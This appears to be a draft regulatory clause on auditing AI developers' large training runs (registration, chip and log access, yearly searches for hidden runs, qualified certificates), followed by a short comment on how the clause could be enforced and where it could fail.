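*The developer shall register every training run above 10²⁵ operations and give an outside auditor its chip inventory and logs. Each year, it shall fund a search for runs that an independent body has hidden from the auditor, and publish how many the auditor missed. One year after the standards body confirms that the method finds at least 90% of runs above 10²⁶ operations, the auditor shall give a verdict of pass or fail. Until then, every certificate shall state that nobody has ruled out undisclosed runs.*

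An auditor could check the register, the access and the yearly search from the first day. Developers would pay for the searches, and buyers could use the published results to judge how far to trust the method. The clause could still fail if the standards body never made a decision, so the committee should also require it to publish a yes-or-no decision every year, with reasons.
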